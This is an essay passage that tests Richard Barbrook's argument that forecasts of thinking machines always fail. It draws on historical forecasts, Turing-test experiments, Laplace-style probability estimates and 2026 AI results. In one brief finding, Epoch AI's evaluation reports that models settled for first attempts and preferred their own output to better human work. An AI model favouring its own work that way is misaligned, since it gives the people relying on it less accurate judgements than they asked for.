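"Man-Computer Symbiosis", a paper Licklider wrote before he joined ARPA, records that estimate. Licklider used this military forecast of thinking machines to argue for building useful tools in the meantime, which is close to what Barbrook wanted. He expected people to spend five years developing a partnership with computers and fifteen years using it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". People would set the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work.

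Simon's twenty-year forecast is also less extreme in context. Books and articles often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, the same year as Simon's ten-year forecast. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines. That doubt seems too strong, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and people can keep it even in work that machines do better. But the passage undercuts Barbrook, who cites Simon while describing a fully automated economy. Simon expected people to keep working, with more of them maintaining the system and fewer running it from day to day.

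The table omits the most notorious forecast of the period because it may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the moon. According to a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

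### Scoring Turing's forecast

Turing's forecast is the hardest to fit to Barbrook's pattern. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person after five minutes of questions. Barbrook himself writes that Turing emphasised a wait of "at least five decades", but on the next page he writes that the passing of the test "was always imminent". HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend* gives a range of 50 to 100 years, though the forecast in Turing's paper gives only the lower figure.

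Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Three of the four machines were *large language models*, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. The other was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. In some games the researchers told the model to adopt the persona of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and mostly answered in fewer than five words.

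After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games. The table gives each machine's win rate, which is how often the interrogator took it for the person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
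| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators are right 70% of the time, as in Turing's prediction, the machine wins 30% of the time. With a persona, both models easily exceeded 30% in both groups. Without it, they exceeded 30% among the Prolific participants but fell just short among the students. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, under which interrogators must do no better than guessing, and concluded that both models met it with the persona. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people it competed against.

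The results also suggest that Turing's threshold was low. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA came within three percentage points of it, well within the margin of error for only 73 games. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was the human because it was too rude or sarcastic to match their idea of an AI. Judges in 2000 would have had different expectations, so the experiment can't show how a program of that time would have scored.

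Still, there is little sign that any machine met Turing's deadline. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool expert judges, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize. It also describes a large online experiment from 2023 in which people talking to a bot recognised it as one only 60% of the time. That test was easier for the bot, because each person talked to only one partner and had nobody to compare it with. Turing's fifty-year forecast was therefore perhaps 20 to 25 years too early, while Simon's ten-year forecast was about 30 years too early.

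Turing's estimate of the hardware was further off. He thought a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would be enough. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so storing it would take hundreds of times that capacity even if each number took up only one binary digit.

In the same passage, he also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Barbrook's own writing is evidence that this second forecast failed, since in 2004 he was still writing that machines were incapable of "thinking".

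Passing the imitation game shows that a machine can succeed at a task, but doesn't prove that it has human-level intelligence or consciousness. Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of how humanlike a machine seems. Their interrogators hardly treated it as an intelligence test, asking about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and making small talk in 61%. Interrogators were more often right when they judged a witness to be human because it did *not* know something.

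This fits a remark that Barbrook quotes in a footnote from the computer writer Ted Nelson, who called AI "an ever-receding frontier" because a technique stops looking intelligent once people understand it. Barbrook uses the remark to support his claim that AI had turned out to be a contradiction in terms, but it also offers a different explanation for why AI seems never to arrive. Forecasters may keep postponing the date, or the public may stop counting what machines have already done. A good answer about chess or arithmetic, which might have helped a machine pass as intelligent in 1950, could by 2025 reveal that it was a machine.

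### What other researchers expected

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to what most researchers believed. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI publications contained nothing about how fast the field would move, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it than optimists. Shannon, one such sceptic, wrote in 1963 that machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Two years earlier he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function of its own. Today's language models work rather like that, although they run on conventional digital hardware.

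John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, was even less impressed. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computers was "static". Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. He called talk about a future that nobody could disprove "good clean fun".

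Cold War institutions also published sceptical views and acted on them. In 1965, RAND published "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the AI methods of the day, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct. In 1966, soon after IBM showed a translating computer at the World's Fair, an official committee found that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation projects.

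The earliest known survey dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". The answers were:

- 20 years or less: 27%
- 20 to 50 years: 32%
- More than 50 years: 42%

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Nearly three-quarters of these researchers expected to wait more than twenty years, and the largest group expected to wait beyond 2022. In 1972, then, only an optimistic minority of the field would have told Barbrook that thinking machines were a couple of decades away.

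Published forecasts then nearly disappeared. A collection of 65 individual forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Each was a calculation of when computers would match an estimate of the brain's processing power. According to Moravec, McCarthy had founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977, McCarthy was saying it would take "five to 500 years". That was more modest, but nobody could prove it wrong for centuries. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge.

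Excitement about AI returned in the early 1980s, mainly over *expert systems*, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that this boom had little to do with human-level intelligence.

Researchers had also learned to distrust the reasoning that Barbrook finds in the IBM pavilion. A 1982 article in *Fortune* described the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple working system is the first step to an intelligent machine. AI researcher Patrick Winston told the magazine that when money was hard to get, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This supports the view that researchers made large promises to raise money, not to hide anything for their sponsors.

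### Forecasts since the 1990s

Of the 65 forecasts in the collection, only five come from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 come from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists, and 23 come from interviews that Alexander Kruel, an enthusiast, conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked with an institute co-founded by one of those futurists, and Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. If their contacts had been machine learning researchers instead, they might have found quite different forecasts.

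Barbrook draws on a similarly narrow group. His examples from the 2000s are Kurzweil, the writer Vernor Vinge and Honda's website, which presented the Asimo robot as a forerunner of sentient machines. Kurzweil and Vinge were waiting for the *Singularity*, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to drive further progress. Barbrook treats them as direct successors to Simon and Minsky, but most experts had given up such forecasts during the two decades in between, which weakens his claim that the imaginary future "is always the same". It would be more accurate to say that the forecast was popular in the 1960s, lost most of its expert support, and came back with different people.

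Kurzweil's forecast also differs from Good's. He named a decade, the 2020s, and as long as he keeps to it, the time left shrinks every year. By the end of 2029 he will have been right or wrong about the hardware, which is all he firmly commits to in the passage Barbrook quotes.

More recent forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 2016 a group of AI experts estimated how many years it would take for each of a list of specific AI milestones to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) checked their estimates after about seven years and judged that machines had progressed more slowly than predicted at playing games and in robotics, as Barbrook would expect, but faster at writing text and computer code.

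## What past failures say about present AI forecasts

At the end of *New York Prophecies*, Barbrook wrote that the history of discredited prophecies "should encourage deep scepticism about its contemporary iterations". Forecasts of thinking machines had failed repeatedly, so he argued that people should expect new ones to fail too. He also thought the forecasts had outlived their failures because they gave military research a "great cover story" and drew attention away from what computers were doing to people's jobs. Each reason holds without the other, since honest forecasters can be wrong repeatedly and even a first forecast can serve someone's interests.

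### How much seventy years of failure proves

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to believe about an event when all one has is a record of whether it has happened. Applied to AI, his rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these chances over the next *m* years, most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

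P(success within m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

The Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had been trying to build human-level machine intelligence for 70 years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20/91 chance, or about 22%, that it will arrive in the next 20 years. This estimate supports neither the claim that it will come within a couple of decades nor the claim that it never will. The same calculation gave 29% in 2004, when Barbrook wrote his essay, so another 22 years of failure lowered the estimate by only seven percentage points.

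The rule also casts doubt on one of Barbrook's complaints. Late in *Imaginary Futures*, he writes that AI's promoters "just kept on postponing the arrival of their imaginary future". His example is a group of British Telecom scientists who announced, after AI missed Turing's date of 2000, that a thinking machine would take another 15 years. He calls this "ideological legerdemain". But under Laplace's rule, the chance of success reaches 50% only after another n + 1 years, so the expected wait grows with every year of failure. A forecaster who learned only that the machines had not arrived would have to postpone the date by two years every year. I. J. Good's forecasts slipped at that rate between 1962 and 1970. The match is probably luck, but postponement can be an honest response to failure. If the British Telecom scientists meant the imitation game, their forecast was about ten years too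 early.

The answer changes a lot with the date at which the counting starts. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tried three starting points. Here they are, applied to the 20 years from 2026:

| Start of the count | Years of failure by 2026 | Chance of success by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800, the Industrial Revolution | 226 | 8% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 22% |
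| 2000, when computing power to match the brain became affordable | 26 | 43% |

There is a reasonable case for the latest date. If human-level intelligence needs a lot of computing power, the failures of the 1960s showed mainly that the computers were too small.

The definition of success also matters, but the formula doesn't account for it. It gives 22% both to a machine that could do half of all office jobs and to one that could do all of them, provided neither exists yet. If success had meant beating the world chess champion or passing the imitation game, the record would already include a success. Davidson lists this insensitivity to the exact goal among the method's weaknesses.

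### Starting from a more sensible estimate

A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that, before any failures have been counted, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Even McCarthy and his colleagues, who hoped for a significant advance in one summer, were less optimistic than that.

Davidson therefore replaces the one-in-two chance for the first year with a much smaller one. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes:

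P(success within m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers 300, within a range of 100 to 1,000, after comparing AI with other kinds of ambitious research. One comparison uses 11 major scientific and technological projects, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson calls all these comparisons fairly weak, but the result depends on them more than on anything else.

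With N at 300, the chance of success in the 20 years from 2026 is 20/389, or about 5%. In 1956 the same formula would have given 20/319, or about 6%. Seventy years of failure have barely changed the estimate, because someone who expected the work to take centuries has little reason to be surprised that it isn't done yet. The change is even smaller for someone who held the first estimate firmly. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), 100 failures cut a loosely held estimate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but cut one held ten times as firmly only to 1 in 110.

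This undermines the argument from failure more than the 22% does. Davidson concludes that anyone who in 2021 gave AI less than about a 5% chance of success by 2036 must have thought from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Barbrook may well have thought so. If so, his scepticism came from his view of what machines are, and the failed forecasts added little to it.

Counting in years also treats 1960 and 2025 as if they involved equal effort. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to build the largest AI systems as one trial. Each doubling counts as about 70 trials, whether it takes ten years or six months. This raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%, because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly. Counting growth in the total work done by researchers gave 8%. With the most favourable inputs and a start in 2000,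 the figure reached 28%. After allowing for the possibility that nobody can build such a machine, Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

All these figures describe what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that it had not yet succeeded. They exclude evidence of how close the machines have come. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were still far from the goal. By 2026 there was much more of this evidence, and much of it suggested that the near-term figures were too low.

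### Who gains from the promise

The argument from interest does not need a long record of failed forecasts. Barbrook put it sarcastically in 2004: "Bringing on the Singularity seems much more friendly than collaborating with American imperialism." In a 2022 podcast interview (Sheffield, *Richard Barbrook on libertarianism, neoliberalism and "Californian Ideology"*), he said that in both Cold War powers the fantasies about a technology had to "come first to get the funding", whereas many people assume that engineers build the technology first and fantasies grow up around it. He was talking about computer networks, but the point applies equally well to AI.

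In a brief comment on the new AI industry in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, an interview by Schneider (2023), Barbrook named AI and cryptocurrency as areas where "the Californian Ideology reproduces itself again", drawing in a mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs. He expected the glamour to fade, as it had for writing phone apps, which is now "just another job". He was commenting on who joins the industry and why, not on what its programs can do.

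David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, makes a fuller version of the argument in an interview by Riley (2026) in *Back to the Futurity*. Karpf read through the old issues of *Wired* for his book *Vaporware, Inc.*, about how Silicon Valley sells the future to control the present. He says professional futurists made the predictions in the 1990s, whereas billionaires now make their own. Karpf thinks the industry's finances cannot add up, and says SpaceX's valuation makes sense only if AI becomes 90% of the world economy and SpaceX becomes 90% of AI.

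The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2025) apply the argument to employment in *The AI Con*. They treat "AI" as a marketing term for an assortment of technologies, and argue that the hype helps employers replace people with cheaper and worse substitutes. In their view, warnings that AI could destroy humanity also help sell it by making it sound powerful.

In its strongest form, the argument is that outsiders should give AI companies' predictions very little weight because they often cannot check them in time. The people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that sell them, and the same prediction can raise a share price, persuade an employer to cut staff and persuade a government to buy. The argument fits the companies of 2026 much better than it fits IBM in 1964.

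In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reach a cautious conclusion for different reasons. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their habits, rules and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Their argument does not depend on anyone's motives, and refuting it would take very fast adoption rather than just better machines.

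The usual reply to the argument from interest is that a motive is a reason to check a forecast, not evidence that it is false. IBM had an obvious commercial motive for calling the computer a "quick moron", but that was a fair description in the 1960s. If a company would announce that human-level AI was near whether or not it was true, the announcement carries no information, and a listener who put the chance at 22% beforehand should still put it at 22%. The announcement would count against the forecast only if companies were more likely to make such claims when they were false. That can happen, as when researchers short of money in the 1970s began to exaggerate, but a critic has to show it in each case.

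Karpf runs into this difficulty. He admits that AI companies "keep on passing benchmarks" that would have surprised him a year or two earlier, and that he had not foreseen AI's effect on programming when he finished his manuscript in January 2026. Yet he says the companies' stories about the future are "still obviously false". His case about the valuations is strong, but it concerns prices, and as he points out, the dot-com crash did not show that the internet was worthless.

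A Marxist can also disagree with Barbrook. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, accepts that there is a bubble and that nobody should take every claim from an AI laboratory at face value. But he thinks current methods are on track to produce artificial general intelligence, and complains that left-wing scepticism has "warped many otherwise hardnosed perspectives".

Self-interested promises can also be partly self-fulfilling. If the fantasy has to come first to attract funding, that funding then pays for the computers and researchers that raise the odds in Davidson's calculation. Barbrook seems not to have noticed this, perhaps because he believes, as he told Schneider, that ideology does not create reality.

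### What machines could do by late 2026

Barbrook judged in 2004 that "computers never became intelligent", and in the book he decided that artificial intelligence was a contradiction in terms. The 2004 judgement was fair for the computers he knew, but calling artificial intelligence a contradiction in terms is a claim about every possible computer, so a single clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

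In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with extensive help from AI, that blow-up can happen with no outside force at all. Terence Tao (2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A computer can check both proofs step by step, so nobody has to trust the companies involved. When McCarthy debated Lighthill, he compared AI to the problem of turbulence, and AI has now settled a basic question about the equations behind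 turbulence.

If intelligence means the ability to solve hard problems, these proofs overturn Barbrook's claim, but they do not show that machines have reached human level in every area. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

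Models can fail at much easier tasks. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

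By the definition used in the calculations above, 2026 still counts as a year of failure. The main reason not to rely on this count is that it gives a machine that helps settle a famous problem the same zero as one that can barely play tic-tac-toe.

The results also weaken Barbrook's explanation that people stopped believing in thinking machines because using computers had shown them how dumb computers were. Villarreal describes AI as ubiquitous online, in schools and at work, so a great many people now use it directly, and what they learn from using it is much more mixed.

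The Navier–Stokes result does not affect Barbrook's other claims. A proof about fluids is not evidence that a machine is conscious. The result may even strengthen his point about hidden labour, since it led to a dispute about whose work lay behind it. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whoever is right, "10,000 agents in 88 hours" leaves out the people who built the agents and chose the problem.

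### Forecasts made in November 2026

Informed people still disagree widely about AI timelines, as two forecasts from the same month show. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

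Neither forecast fits Barbrook's pattern well. Their horizons are about 4 and 14 years, and Patel's date has moved closer, whereas Good's kept moving away. The record of failure can't justify either forecast, since Laplace's rule gives only a 5% chance by 2030 and 16% by 2040, so both forecasters must be relying on other evidence.

Much of Patel's evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics, and the argument is weakest where it extends that progress to every other field. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. No such check exists for deciding which finding in a report matters most, and Epoch AI found the models weak at that task. Patel could be repeating the "first-step fallacy" that *Fortune* described in 1982. But a machine can also often score the results of programming AI systems and running experiments on them, which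 makes Patel's claim about AI researchers more plausible than the one about every field.

Forecasters now have measured trends, which are firmer evidence than they had in the 1960s. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and then found the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model had reached about an hour. If the trend continues, the length will grow roughly elevenfold in two years.

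Simon and Minsky had no curve like METR's. Moravec did extrapolate one, but it tracked the power of computers rather than the tasks they complete. METR's curve also lets people catch a mistaken forecast early. Someone who predicts a doubling in seven months will soon know whether it happened, but Pierce could only ask Minsky whether he would live to see a thinking machine. Still, METR's tasks have clear scores, and success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. The gap between 98% and 86% in *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that models may be reliable only on tasks much shorter than the longest they can sometimes finish.

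### When a promised technology arrives

Barbrook also makes an argument about what happens when a forecast comes true, using the internet as his example. In the 1960s a commission led by the sociologist Daniel Bell predicted that computer networks would carry the United States into a new kind of society by the 2000s. The networks were built, and Barbrook credits the forecasters with predicting this and with foreseeing that people would make their own media and that copyright would weaken online. But the divisions of nation, class and culture that the network was supposed to heal remained, and "it was still business as usual".

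Barbrook also argues that the promise was used in the meantime to justify existing inequality: "What would be in the future, justified what was in the present." Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, said in 1996 that society was not divided into haves and have-nots, because those without the technology were only "have-laters". This view made inequality look temporary and let people who already had the technology present themselves as pioneers.

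One could say much the same of AI, and no proof or benchmark would refute it. A machine that could do any office job would immediately give employers what Barbrook thought IBM had promised them at its pavilion. Whether it also fulfilled the matching promise to workers would depend on who owned it and how the owners shared the proceeds. Barbrook did not take the argument this far in 2007 because he thought such machines would never be built. Villarreal, who thinks they will be, expects them to open "a new phase of class struggle".
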